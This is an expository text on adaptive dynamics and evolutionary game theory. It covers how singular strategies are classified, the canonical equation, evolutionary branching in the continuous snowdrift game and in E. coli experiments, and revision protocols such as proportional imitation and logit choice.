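Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, classified singular strategies by a and b, the second derivatives of invasion fitness s_x(y) with respect to the resident's trait x and the mutant's trait y, evaluated at the singular strategy. These derivatives measure how invasion fitness curves as each trait changes.

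If we measure x and y from the singular strategy, invasion fitness near it is approximately

s_x(y) ≈ ½·(y − x)·(b·y − a·x).

This is a factorised version of an expansion in *Adaptive Dynamics* (Metz, Geritz and colleagues, 1995). Two numbers are enough because s_x(x) must be zero for every x, which fixes the remaining coefficient. Four properties follow by substitution:

1. *Does the singular strategy resist nearby mutants?* With residents at x = 0, a mutant's fitness is b·y²/2. The strategy is uninvadable if b is negative.
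2. *Does evolution approach it by small steps?* The selection gradient is (b − a)·x/2, which points back toward zero if a is greater than b. The strategy is then convergence stable.
3. *Can it spread when rare?* A mutant at y = 0 has fitness a·x²/2, so it can invade nearby residents if a is positive.
4. *Can two types coexist nearby?* Types at equal distances on opposite sides have fitness (a + b)·x² against each other. Both can invade if a + b is positive.

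These conditions allow eight combinations:

| Values of a and b | Uninvadable | Convergence stable | Spreads when rare | Coexistence nearby | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b < a < 0 | yes | yes | no | no | population approaches by ever smaller steps |
| b < 0 < a < −b | yes | yes | yes | no | population approaches and stays |
| b < 0 and a > −b | yes | yes | yes | yes | two types may coexist for a while, then one remains |
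| 0 < b < a | no | yes | yes | yes | population approaches, then splits |
| 0 < a < b | no | no | yes | yes | population moves away |
| a < 0 and b > −a | no | no | no | yes | population moves away |
| a < 0 < b < −a | no | no | no | no | population moves away |
| a < b < 0 | yes | no | no | no | population stays only if it starts there |

The last row is the Garden of Eden. In the joint project, a is −2 and b is −1, so the mutants that can invade are those between one and two times as far from the singular strategy as the residents. The singular strategy cannot invade even when a single large mutation produces it. For example, a mutant with an effort of 1 earns less among residents whose effort is 0.9 than those residents earn among themselves.

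The first row looks paradoxical, because the population approaches a strategy that cannot invade it. Suppose that a is −1 and b is −2. Mutants can then invade only if they lie between half the residents' distance from the singular strategy and the full distance. Each successful mutation therefore takes the population at most halfway to the singular strategy, so the population keeps getting closer but never reaches it.

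In the third row, residents on one side of the singular strategy can coexist with mutants on the other. Geritz and colleagues show that only mutants between the two types can then invade. The two types become more similar until one remains, so the temporary diversity does not change the final outcome.

The fourth row describes a branching point. Every mutant with a slightly different trait value can invade a population that has reached this point, and once two types coexist there, selection makes their traits diverge, as the next section explains.

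For the birds, a = 1/w² + 2 and b = 1/w² − 2. When w = 0.5, a is 6 and b is 2, so the singular beak size is a branching point. When w = 1, competition extends further, a is 3 and b is −1, so the same beak size is uninvadable. The switch between these outcomes happens at w ≈ 0.71. The selection gradient does not depend on w, so an observer could not tell from the direction of beak size evolution towards zero whether the population would split.

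Hawk–Dove falls on a boundary of this classification. With a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, a mutant that escalates with probability y among residents that escalate with probability x has an advantage of (y − x)·(1 − 2x). At the even mixture, a = 4 and b = 0. Evolution approaches this mixture, but once residents play it, every mutant does as well as they do, so the value of b does not determine whether mutants can invade. The 1973 stability condition shows that they cannot. Day and Taylor conclude that branching points cannot occur in games with linear payoffs.

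Metz and colleagues credit the general classification to Peter Taylor, who co-developed the replicator equation and derived the classification in a different form in 1989.

### The canonical equation

The gradient gives the direction of evolution but not its speed. To find the speed, Dieckmann and Law began with the births and deaths of individuals. In a population of n residents, each gives birth at rate B. A small fraction μ of births produces a mutant, whose trait differs from its parent's by a random step h. Steps up and down are equally likely, and h has variance v.

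New mutants appear at the rate μ·B·n. A mutant whose trait differs from the resident's by h grows at the rate D(x)·h. Its descendants die out if this rate is negative, and may die out by chance even if it is positive, because the mutant starts as a single individual. When birth and death rates are constant and the growth rate is positive, its descendants survive with probability 1 minus the ratio of its death rate to its birth rate, or about D(x)·h/B. A mutant that succeeds shifts the population's trait value by h.

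The expected rate of change is therefore μ·B·n times the average of h·D(x)·h/B over the favourable steps. The birth rate B cancels. The average of h² over all steps is v, and the favourable half of the steps contributes half of that. The result is the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

dx/dt = ½·μ·v·n·D(x).

Mutation enters the equation through both μ and v. The equation contains the variance of mutational steps rather than their typical size because a larger step carries the population further and, if favourable, is also more likely to succeed. A larger population evolves faster because it produces more mutants.

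In the bird example, suppose that one birth in ten million produces a mutant, that mutational steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, and that each bird gives birth at rate 2. At a beak size of 0.5 there are 75,000 birds, and a mutant appears about every 67 units of time. Only about one mutant in 400 succeeds, so a successful one appears about every 25,000 units. Beak size initially falls by 0.0000005 per unit of time and takes about 690,000 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

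These numbers are also consistent with the assumption that mutations are rare. A typical successful mutant has a growth advantage of about 1.7% and takes roughly 1,300 time units to replace the residents, far less than the 25,000 units between successful mutants. If one birth in 100,000 produced a mutant, a successful one would appear every 250 units. Several mutants would then be spreading at once, and the derivation would no longer apply.

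The replicator equation for two strategies has a form similar to that of the canonical equation. In dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[(Ax)_1 − (Ax)_2], the factor x(1 − x) is the variance in a population where a share x uses strategy 1, and the payoff difference corresponds to the gradient. Day and Taylor show that the replicator equation for any number of strategies is a special case of a more general equation in which the rate of change is variation times gradient. In the replicator equation the variation is already present, whereas in the canonical equation it must first arise by mutation.

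### When the equation is accurate

The canonical equation describes an average path, which Dieckmann and Law compared with simulations of predators and prey whose body sizes evolve together. Ten runs from the same starting point took different routes, but their average followed the equation closely. For other parameter values there were two possible end points, and runs that started near the boundary between them split into two groups, which no single average path can represent. Under the equation, coevolution also need not reach a singular strategy. For some parameter values the body sizes cycled forever, and for others the predator died out.

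The canonical equation is exact only as mutational steps become infinitely small, or if invasion fitness relative to the birth rate is linear in the mutant's trait. With finite steps, evolution slows down near an uninvadable strategy because more and more mutations overshoot the range of favourable values. Dieckmann and Law predicted that the remaining distance would shrink in proportion to t^(−1/3), instead of exponentially as in the equation, and the exponent in their simulation was −0.315. A population may therefore remain some way from a continuously stable strategy for a long time.

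Later work made the derivation rigorous. According to Gupta, Metz and Tran (2012), in *A new proof for the convergence of an individual based model*, Nicolas Champagnat proved in 2006 that a large population with rare mutations behaves like a trait substitution sequence, in which all individuals share one trait value and that value jumps whenever a mutant takes over. The time a mutant needs to take over grows with the logarithm of the population size n, while mutants appear at a rate proportional to μ·n. To keep the takeovers separate, μ must therefore fall faster than 1/(n·ln n) as the population grows.

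Champagnat, Régis Ferrière and Sylvie Méléard derived several kinds of equation from a single model of individuals that are born, mutate, compete and die, in *Unifying evolutionary dynamics* (2006) and a companion paper, *Individual-based probabilistic models of adaptive evolution and various scaling approximations*. If only the population size goes to infinity, the result is a deterministic equation for the whole distribution of traits, with many types coexisting. If births and deaths also become much faster and mutational steps much smaller, the distribution spreads by diffusion, and chance may still affect it even in very large populations. The trait substitution sequence appears when mutations become rare enough for the population to settle between them. If the jumps in this sequence also shrink to zero, the result is the canonical equation.

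A large population is therefore not enough to justify the canonical equation. Modelling microbes with many competing mutants, for example, may require an equation for the whole trait distribution. However, the limits need not be taken in a particular order. *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics* (2015) takes them all in one step, and *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023) obtains the canonical equation even when mutations are frequent, as long as they are small.

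### Assumptions about reproduction

The standard theory keeps the opening section's assumptions that reproduction is clonal (asexual) and nearly faithful, and that mutations are rare, small and undirected.

Convergence stability depends on mutations being small. In the plot for the birds, residents with a beak size of 0.2 evolve toward zero if mutations are small. But a mutant with a beak size of −0.4 could also invade these residents, and they could invade it. A single large mutation could therefore produce two coexisting types long before the population reached the singular strategy.

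If mutations increase a single trait more often than they decrease it, upward evolution is faster, but selection still removes unfavourable mutations, so the bias does not change the direction of evolution. In *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997) found that for small mutations in one trait, continuous stability is equivalent to long-term dynamic stability for almost any distribution of mutations, provided that some occur in the favourable direction.

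The distribution of mutations matters more when several traits evolve together. If a mutation that increases body size usually also delays maturity, the population does not evolve in the direction in which invasion fitness rises most steeply, and whether it reaches a singular strategy can depend on such correlations between traits. Developers who deliberately design a successor depart further from the assumption, as a later section discusses.

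Clonal reproduction is the least realistic assumption for animals, and Metz lists it in *Fitness* (2006) among the conditions for a general definition of invasion fitness. Models of sexual populations still often lead to an equation of the same form, with inherited variation in place of the factors for mutation and population size. Geritz and colleagues explain that a steeper gradient speeds up evolution by giving each favourable mutant a better chance of surviving its first generations in a clonal population that depends on new mutations, and by making existing gene variants spread faster in a sexual population with plenty of variation. Predictions about the direction of evolution therefore apply to sexual populations better than predictions about its speed.

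## Evolutionary branching, its tests and its critics (since 1996)

In evolutionary branching, a population evolves to a trait value that does worse than every value near it, called a branching point, and then splits into two types. This is surprising because selection favours mutants that do better than the residents. Branching attracted attention in the late 1990s because it suggested how one species could become two in the same place, without a geographical barrier.

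### High and low investors

The payoff tables in the earlier sections take cooperators and defectors as given, but *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) argues that real strategies are rarely all-or-nothing. In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004), Michael Doebeli, Christoph Hauert and Timothy Killingback asked where distinct cooperators and defectors might come from. They analysed the continuous snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck behind a snowdrift and each chooses how much to shovel. Shovelling is tiring, but it frees both of them. EvoLudo, a website with tutorials on such games, gives a biological example. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns the sucrose around them into food, which their neighbours can also eat.

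Someone who invests y with a partner who invests x earns B(x + y) − C(y). The benefit depends on the total investment and the cost only on one's own. Let investments range from 0 to 1, with

B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(z) = 4.56z − 1.6z².

Each additional bit of joint work brings less benefit than the one before, and each additional bit of effort also costs less than the one before. If everyone invests x, a rare mutant that invests y earns more than the residents by

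s_x(y) = (y − x)·(1.44 − 2.6x + 0.2y).

The selection gradient is 1.44 − 2.4x, so the singular investment is 0.6. In the notation of the previous section, a is 5.2 and b is 0.4, so the singular investment is a branching point. The table shows what happens as investment approaches 0.6.

| Everyone invests | Gain from investing 0.1 less | Gain from investing 0.1 more | Investment that earns least |
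|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.022 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.010 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.014 | −0.010 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | −0.022 | 1 |

A mutant's payoff depends on its own investment and on what everyone else invests. When everyone invests 0.55, a mutant investing 0.25 has the lowest payoff, and selection moves the population away from that minimum, toward 0.6. As the population moves, the minimum moves in the same direction, seven times as far in this game, and the two meet at 0.6. Selection therefore brings the population to a payoff minimum even though it favours mutants with higher payoffs at every step.

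Two effects together produce this. When partners invest a lot, they already provide most of the benefit, so an individual does better by investing less. When partners invest little, it does better by investing more. This keeps returning the population to 0.6. When all of an individual's partners invest 0.6, however, the cost levels off faster than the benefit as its own investment rises, so an intermediate investment gives the lowest payoff.

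Away from 0.6, a slightly better type replaces the old one. But types that invest 0.55 and 0.65 each gain 0.014 when rare, so neither can eliminate the other. Geritz and colleagues point out that a population with finite mutational steps becomes mixed a little before it reaches the singular value. In this example, with steps of 0.01, this can happen once the residents are within about 0.011 of 0.6.

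When two types x_1 and x_2 coexist, a rare mutant's advantage is

0.2·(y − x_1)·(y − x_2).

This is negative for any mutant between the two types and positive for any mutant outside them. If the residents invest 0.55 and 0.65, a mutant that invests 0.66 spreads, and the 0.65 type, now in the middle, dies out. The same happens at the lower end, and selection for divergence becomes stronger as the gap widens. Eventually one type, about 59% of the population, invests everything and the other invests nothing.

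Everyone now earns 2.69, down from 3.02 before the split. They would each earn 3.46 if everyone invested 0.93. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) call this kind of divergence the "tragedy of the commune", an existing term. The types go all the way to the extremes because both functions are quadratic. In another EvoLudo example, the benefit levels off and the high investors stop at an intermediate value.

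### What removes the split

The coefficient 1.6 in the cost function determines whether the population splits. If we replace it with k and adjust the other cost coefficient to keep the singular investment at 0.6, then b = 2·(k − 1.4), where 1.4 is the matching coefficient in the benefit function.

If k is 1.2, the cost no longer flattens out faster than the benefit. In a population that invests 0.6, mutants that invest 0.5 or 0.7 now earn 0.002 less than the residents, and the population stays as it is. The split can even reverse. If the population starts with only full investors and non-investors, the replicator equation keeps both, with about 61% full investors. But a mutant that invests 0.6 earns 0.048 more than either type. Intermediate mutants keep spreading, and the two types become more similar until only one is left. Sasaki and Okada showed that this merging occurs whenever k is below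 1.4. The stable mixture in a game with two strategies, such as Hawk–Dove, may therefore exist only because the model leaves out intermediate strategies.

If k is 3, the bottom of the valley is still at 0.6 when everyone invests 0.6, but populations now evolve away from that point, toward full investment if they start above it and toward none if they start below it. With small mutations, a population can split only if k is between 1.4 and 2.8.

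Kisdi's *Trade-off geometries and the adaptive dynamics of two co-evolving species* describes the same sequence for a wide class of models in which improving one trait worsens another. If similar types can coexist near the singular strategy, increasing the curvature of the trade-off first turns a stable endpoint into a branching point and then into a point that repels the population. Biologists have documented many trade-offs, but their exact shape is hard to measure. Kisdi writes that the choice of shape is often the least justified assumption in a model, yet it determines whether branching occurs.

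### Bacteria that split in the laboratory

Bacteria suit the theory well because they reproduce clonally and can go through more than a thousand generations in half a year. In one series of experiments, biologists grew populations of *E. coli* from genetically uniform cells in well-mixed cultures with glucose and acetate as food. Every day for 183 days, they moved a sample to fresh medium, which allowed about 6.7 generations of growth a day. *E. coli* eats the glucose first and excretes acetate. When the glucose runs out, it pauses and then switches to acetate.

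Several populations split into two lasting types. Slow switchers grow faster on glucose but take a long time to start using acetate, and use it poorly. Fast switchers grow more slowly while glucose is plentiful but then switch quickly to acetate. The cultures were well mixed, so the types could not have diverged by living in different places.

The biologists also froze samples during the experiment and later sequenced three of the populations at 16 points in their history. In all three, mutations linked to slow switching spread first, and their share exceeded 65% by generation 342. This probably left more acetate uneaten late in each day. Around that time, mutations linked to fast switching began to spread, many of them in or near genes that control the use of acetate or glucose. The slow switchers then acquired further mutations. No mutation took over any population. Of the 45 mutations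 in the sequenced cells, 21 affected a gene that had also mutated in the same type of switcher in another population, so the three populations evolved similarly even at the genetic level.

Branching requires each type to gain when it is rare, so coexistence alone would not have been good evidence for it. In a clonal population, two lineages with different useful mutations can slow each other's spread for hundreds of generations before one wins, a process called clonal interference. If either fast or slow switchers had declined when rare among the other type, the theory would have been wrong about these populations. Experiments in at least two of the three populations found that the rare type had the advantage. Clonal interference may still explain some of the variation within each type. Random drift explains hardly any of it, because with an effective population of about 33 million, chance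 would almost never change a mutation's share by even one percentage point between samples.

Another part of the theory is that competition for food drives the types apart. In another experiment with *E. coli* that had diversified in this way, the types became more similar when the experimenters relaxed the competition between them, and diverged again when they restored it. If the types had stayed just as different under relaxed competition, it would have been hard to argue that competition was maintaining the difference.

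The experiments match the theory less well at the start of the process. In the standard models, a uniform population approaches the branching point by many small steps, and the two branches often move apart symmetrically. The bacteria instead split through a few mutations with large effects. The sequenced fast switchers carried 6 to 10 mutations each, while the slow switchers carried only 3 to 5 and remained more like their ancestor. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that competition can favour rare types and keep a population divided, but much weaker evidence that a uniform population first evolved to a fitness minimum.

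Adaptation does not always lead toward a split. *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, another bacterium, also diversifies into specialists in the laboratory. In *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations*, Buckling, Wills and Colegrave let a population adapt, then allowed each of its most common genotypes to diversify on its own. Fitness had increased over time, but the ability to diversify had fallen greatly. This is consistent with the mathematics, since a population that adapts to one niche may reach a fitness peak instead of a valley. We therefore cannot assume that branching will occur whenever several niches are available.

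### The dispute over adaptive dynamics

In 2005 Waxman and Gavrilets reviewed adaptive dynamics by answering twenty questions about it. They concluded that it gives useful approximations for studying various evolutionary questions, a more modest claim than saying it explains the origin of species. Much of the dispute is about what happens when these approximations fail.

Sexual reproduction is the most serious difficulty for evolutionary branching. Suppose that offspring invest halfway between their parents, and that the snowdrift population has already split into full investors and non-investors. If they mate at random, about 49% of couples are mixed, and their offspring invest 0.5. The payoff to these offspring is only about 2% lower than everyone else's. Selection that weak cannot remove them as fast as mating produces them, so they fill the gap between the two types again. The types stay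 separate only if individuals mate mostly with their own type, and a model of investment alone does not include any reason for them to do so.

Supporters of the theory accept much of this. Geritz and colleagues wrote that branching in a clonal model is not the same as speciation, because such a model cannot address reproductive isolation. Kisdi mentions that a sexual population could instead evolve, for example, lasting genetic variation within one species or a difference between males and females. Clonal organisms avoid the problem because a full investor's offspring are also full investors unless they mutate.

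A split can also be very slow to start. In the snowdrift population at 0.6, a mutant that differs by 0.01 has an advantage of only 0.00002. When everyone invested 0.5, a mutant that invested 0.51 had an advantage of 0.0024, about 120 times as much. If these numbers are growth advantages per generation, chance outweighs the smaller one in any population well below 50,000. Clonal reproduction does not help, but large populations do, and many clonal organisms have them. Larger mutations also help because the advantage grows with the square of the mutation's size, so a mutant that differs by 0.1 has an advantage a hundred times larger.

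Weak selection is also a problem for the derivation. Geritz, Metz and Rueffler acknowledge in *Mutual invadability near evolutionarily singular strategies for multivariate traits* that invasions close to a branching point are too slow for each to finish before the next mutant appears. They therefore treat a type as a cloud of similar variants, which in their simulation widens and then splits in two. Kisdi (2020), in *TPB and the invasion of adaptive dynamics*, also maintains that the theory's results are robust to how often mutations occur. So this objection seems to affect the proofs and the timing more than the prediction that a large clonal population will split.

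The criticism that the conditions for branching are narrow is harder to settle. The birds of the previous section branch only if competition extends over less than about 0.71 on a beak-size scale whose usable range is −1 to 1. When Geritz and colleagues set it to 0.35 in a simulation, the population branched and one of the new lines later branched again. The environment also limits diversity because, as Geritz and colleagues explained in 1998, n types can generally coexist only if at least n independent features of the environment respond to them, such as the amounts of n different foods.

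None of these conditions is unusual, and theorists have found branching in many models. But modellers can choose the width of competition or the curvature of a cost, so we can infer little about how many species branch from how many models do. The conditions also apply to clonal populations. Whether a population is clonal or sexual, researchers have to measure how costs and competition actually vary with the trait.

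### Large mutations and several traits

In the snowdrift game with k = 1.6, branching does not depend on small mutations. As with the birds, one large mutation, say from 0.3 to 0.7, can produce two coexisting types early. The formula for a mutant's advantage holds for any two coexisting types, however different, so these types also diverge until one invests everything and the other nothing.

Large mutations can split a population when small ones cannot. With k = 3, a population that starts above 0.6 evolves to full investment by small steps. A mutant that then invests 0.95 dies out, but one that invests less than 0.9 can invade and coexist with the full investors. The lower-investing type then evolves toward investing nothing. The range of k between 1.4 and 2.8 therefore applies only to branching by small steps, and a population with larger mutations can split over a wider range.

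Real organisms also have many traits that evolve together, and here the theory is less complete. Geritz and colleagues list five requirements for branching:

1. The point attracts the population.
2. Mutants on opposite sides can invade it in at least one direction.
3. Some of those mutants can coexist with one another.
4. Selection drives the coexisting types apart.
5. The types can continue to coexist while they move apart.

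The first two requirements guarantee the other three for a single trait, but not for several. With several traits, a population may reach a point that mutants can invade, even though no two nearby types can coexist. With three or more traits, a split may also begin and then collapse, after which the population returns to the point and may begin to split again.

The guarantee partly returns if the point attracts the population under small mutations, regardless of the correlations between them. Most published models with several traits have this property. In these models, a split at least begins if nearby mutants can invade. Geritz and colleagues left open whether the split must continue. They found that a population near the branching point generally divides into only two types, although up to n + 1 branches could coexist with n traits.

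When several traits evolve together, the population can also split in more than one direction. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021) found that the direction depends partly on how the population approaches the branching point. As the population moves along the selection gradient, variation builds up at right angles to it, and the population then tends to split in that direction. For example, if a population plays two snowdrift games at once and selection has been raising investment in both tasks equally, variation builds up between individuals that do more of one task and those that do more of the other. A split in that direction produces two kinds of specialist that divide the labour, whereas a split along the gradient would produce some individuals that work hard at both tasks and others that do little of either.

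## Populations that switch strategies instead of breeding (1990–2010)

At first, the economists who took up evolutionary game theory kept the biologists' assumption that individuals inherit their strategies. From about 1990, many of them modelled a fixed population whose members occasionally reconsider their strategies. In these models, payoffs affect only who switches and to which strategy, not how many offspring anyone has.

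### Revision protocols and the mean dynamic

A revision protocol specifies the rate ρ_ij at which agents using strategy i switch to strategy j, given the current payoffs and each strategy's share of the population. Sandholm pictures each agent with an alarm clock that rings at random moments, on average R times per unit of time. When it rings, an agent using strategy i switches to j with probability ρ_ij/R, and otherwise keeps its strategy. Agents are myopic, meaning that they respond to current payoffs without trying to predict what others will do next.

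In a population of N agents, N·x_i of them use strategy i. During a short time dt their clocks ring about N·x_i·R·dt times, so about N·x_i·ρ_ij·dt agents switch from i to j. To find the change in x_i, we add up the switches into strategy i, subtract the switches out of it, and divide by N and dt:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j·ρ_ji − x_i·Σ_j ρ_ij,

where Σ_j means the sum over all strategies j. This is the mean dynamic, and it is simply inflow minus outflow. For example, if 70% of agents use strategy 1 and leave it at rate 0.1, while the other 30% switch to it at rate 0.4, the inflow is 0.12 and the outflow is 0.07, so the share of strategy 1 rises at rate 0.05. Each switch is still a matter of chance, but in a large population the chances average out.

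### How imitation gives back the replicator equation

Suppose that an agent whose clock rings looks at one other agent, picked at random. If the other agent has a higher payoff, the first copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Write π_i for the current payoff of strategy i, and [z]+ for z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The protocol, called proportional imitation, is then

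ρ_ij = x_j·[π_j − π_i]+.

The factor x_j is the chance of meeting someone who uses j, and the agent does not have to know it. Putting this protocol into the mean dynamic gives

dx_i/dt = x_i·Σ_j x_j·([π_i − π_j]+ − [π_j − π_i]+).

One of the two terms in the parentheses is always zero, and their difference is π_i − π_j whichever payoff is higher. The shares sum to one, and the payoffs weighted by the shares sum to the population average π̄, so

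dx_i/dt = x_i·Σ_j x_j·(π_i − π_j) = x_i·(π_i − π̄).

This is the replicator equation, so everything proved about it for inherited strategies also holds for these imitators. In *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, Ania credits Björnerstedt and Weibull's *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996) with linking the imitation of better performers to the replicator equation.

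Other kinds of imitation lead to other equations. If agents copy a role model with probability proportional to its payoff, and otherwise pick another and try again, the result is Maynard Smith's version of the replicator equation, which divides by the average payoff. If agents always copy anyone who earns more, however small the gap, Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the median rather than the mean. Suppose that 60% of a population earn 1, 30% earn 2 and 10% earn 10. The mean is 2.2, so the middle group shrinks under the replicator equation. Under the always-copy rule it grows, because 60% of agents earn less than its members and only 10% earn more.

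### Schlag's argument for proportional imitation

Schlag (1996) derived the rule of imitating in proportion to the payoff gap in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998. In his model, each person repeatedly chooses an action with an uncertain payoff, then sees the action and latest payoff of one other person. People don't remember earlier rounds, but they know that payoffs always lie between a lowest value α and a highest value ω. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever each action's payoff probabilities, and called such rules improving.

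An improving rule has to be imitative, because an action that neither person has just used might be the worst one available, and switching to it could lower the expected payoff.

The obvious imitative rule, copying anyone who did better, is not improving because it does not distinguish a lucky result from a better action. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10. A safe action always pays 3, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. A safe player who observes a risky one sees a higher payoff and switches 40% of the time, while a risky player who observes a safe one switches 60% of the time. More people therefore move to the worse action than away from it, and Schlag shows that a very large population in which both actions are in use ends up choosing only the worse one.

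People see single payoffs but need to respond to averages. Schlag proved that an imitative rule manages this only if net switching is linear. When two people who use different actions observe each other, the probability that the first copies the second, minus the probability that the second copies the first, must be a fixed multiple of the second's payoff minus the first's. Averaging a linear function over many rounds gives the same result as applying it to the average payoffs, which is not true of other functions. The multiple cannot exceed 1/(ω − α), because otherwise some probability would have to be greater than 1. Expected payoffs rise faster when the multiple is larger, so the best rules use exactly 1/(ω − α).

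In the example, a player using proportional imitation copies a better performer with probability equal to one tenth of the payoff gap. A safe player who looks at a risky one switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and a risky player who looks at a safe one switches with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The net flow is now 0.10 toward the better action.

Other rules produce the same net flow as proportional imitation. For example, people could ignore how the other person did and switch more readily the worse they did themselves, with probability (ω − own payoff)/(ω − α). Safe players would then switch with probability 0.7 and risky ones with probability 0.6, which again leaves a net flow of 0.10 but requires far more switching. Of all the best rules, proportional imitation involves the least switching and is the only one under which nobody copies a person who did worse.

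If everyone in a large population adopts this rule, the shares follow a discrete-time version of the replicator equation, at least over any fixed number of rounds. Schlag extends the argument to two populations whose members play a game against each other. The argument depends heavily on people having no memory, because a person who could track past payoffs would learn which action has the higher average and would not need to switch at random.

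### Protocols that do not rely on copying

Imitators cannot adopt a strategy that nobody uses. Economists and mathematicians have also studied several protocols under which agents compare the strategies themselves instead of watching one another. The table lists four of these protocols in the rows below proportional imitation.

| Protocol | Switch rate ρ_ij | What the agent has to know | Mean dynamic, dx_i/dt |
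|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | x_j·[π_j − π_i]+ | own payoff, and one other agent's strategy and payoff | x_i·(π_i − π̄) |
| Best response | 1 if j earns the most, otherwise 0 | which strategy earns the most | 1 − x_i if i earns the most, otherwise −x_i |
| Logit choice | e^(π_j/η) / Σ_k e^(π_k/η) | the payoffs of all strategies, if imprecisely | e^(π_i/η) / Σ_k e^(π_k/η) − x_i |
| Comparison with the average | [π_j − π̄]+ | the population average, and the payoff of one candidate strategy | [π_i − π̄]+ − x_i·Σ_k [π_k − π̄]+ |
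| Pairwise comparison | [π_j − π_i]+ | own payoff, and the payoff of one candidate strategy | Σ_j x_j·[π_i − π_j]+ − x_i·Σ_j [π_j − π_i]+ |

Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced the best-response dynamic in 1991. Agents who reconsider always pick the strategy that does best against the current population. The population therefore moves straight toward that strategy until another becomes better, then turns abruptly. If two strategies tie for best, agents may choose either, so a single starting point can lead to several different paths.

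Under logit choice, agents usually pick the best strategy but sometimes make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. When the noise level η is close to zero, they nearly always choose the best strategy, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. The same choice probabilities arise if agents always pick the strategy that looks best to them but perceive each payoff with a random disturbance of a particular kind.

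Under one switching rule, an agent picks a candidate strategy at random and may switch to it if it earns more than the population average. The agent's own payoff doesn't matter, so an agent who earns 10 when the average is 4 may switch to a strategy that earns 5. The resulting equation is usually called the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, because George Brown and John von Neumann studied it in 1950 for zero-sum games and Nash used a closely related formula to prove that equilibria exist.

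The Smith dynamic, which Smith published in 1984, uses pairwise comparison. An agent picks a candidate strategy at random and switches to it only if it earns more than the agent's current strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, consider this more realistic than comparison with the average payoff, because people are more likely to know their own payoff than everyone's average.

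The formula for pairwise comparison is the one for proportional imitation without the factor x_j. Imitators find candidate strategies by looking at other agents, so they encounter common strategies often and unused ones never. Agents who use pairwise comparison pick a candidate from a list of all strategies, each equally likely. They must then find out what a strategy would earn even if nobody is using it, which is easy for a commuter with a traffic map and hard for a firm considering an untried product.

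Economists wanted to know whether simple agents could give people a reason to expect Nash equilibrium. For that purpose, Sandholm sets four requirements:

1. Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in switching.
2. An agent needs no payoffs except those of its current strategy and the candidate.
3. The population rests at Nash equilibria and nowhere else.
4. Whenever shares are changing, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster.

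Of the five rules, only pairwise comparison meets all the conditions. Best response fails the first because the choice can flip when two payoffs cross. Comparison with the average fails the second, proportional imitation fails the third, and logit choice fails the third and fourth.

### Noise in the prisoner's dilemma

The protocol can matter a lot even when the best choice is obvious, as in the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, where defection always earns 1 more than cooperation. Let x be the share of cooperators.

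Under logit choice, an agent who reconsiders cooperates with probability

e^(π_C/η) / (e^(π_C/η) + e^(π_D/η)) = 1/(1 + e^(1/η)),

because only the payoff difference of 1 matters. The mean dynamic is dx/dt = 1/(1 + e^(1/η)) − x, so the population approaches a share of 1/(1 + e^(1/η)) from any starting point. With a noise level of 0.5, this is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. With a noise level of 1 it is 27%, and with 0.1 it is less than one in 20,000. Under the replicator equation, cooperation dwindles to zero.

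The 12% who cooperate are not always the same agents, because every agent keeps reconsidering and cooperates about 12% of the time. The resting share also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying the payoff table by ten only speeds up the replicator equation. Under logit choice, it has the same effect on the resting share as dividing the noise by ten, and nearly all cooperation disappears.

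| Protocol | dx/dt for the share x of cooperators | Time from 99% to 50% | Time from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | −x(1 − x) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best response | −x | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Pairwise comparison | −x | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Comparison with the average | −x² | 1.0 | 98 |
| Logit choice, noise 0.5 | 0.12 − x | 0.8 | never |

The units of time are arbitrary, since they depend on how often agents reconsider, but the pattern within each row is informative. Imitators start slowly because there are few defectors to copy. When agents compare payoffs with the average, the last cooperators switch very slowly. Once nearly everyone defects, the average is close to a defector's payoff, so defection no longer looks attractive. In a population with no defectors, imitators cooperate forever, while agents following any of the other four protocols begin to defect at once.

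### What carries over from the folk theorem

Protocols for switching strategies are either imitative, where only strategies already in use can spread, or innovative, where unused strategies can also appear. The four parts of the folk theorem link the rest points of the replicator equation to Nash equilibria, and which parts hold depends on the type of protocol.

Hofbauer and Sigmund report that all four parts still hold for imitative dynamics, whatever the exact formula for copying, provided that strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates. These dynamics also have the replicator equation's main weakness, since a population of only Doves is still a rest point even though a Hawk would earn more.

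Under pairwise comparison and comparison with the average, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The first part therefore holds, and the third and fourth hold without conditions on which strategies are present or whether the rest point is stable. In the population of Doves, some agent eventually considers Hawk and switches. A small amount of innovation is enough for this. If agents follow proportional imitation with a weight of 99% and pairwise comparison with a weight of 1%, Hawks appear among the Doves at a rate of 0.01 with the payoffs used earlier, and imitation then helps them spread.

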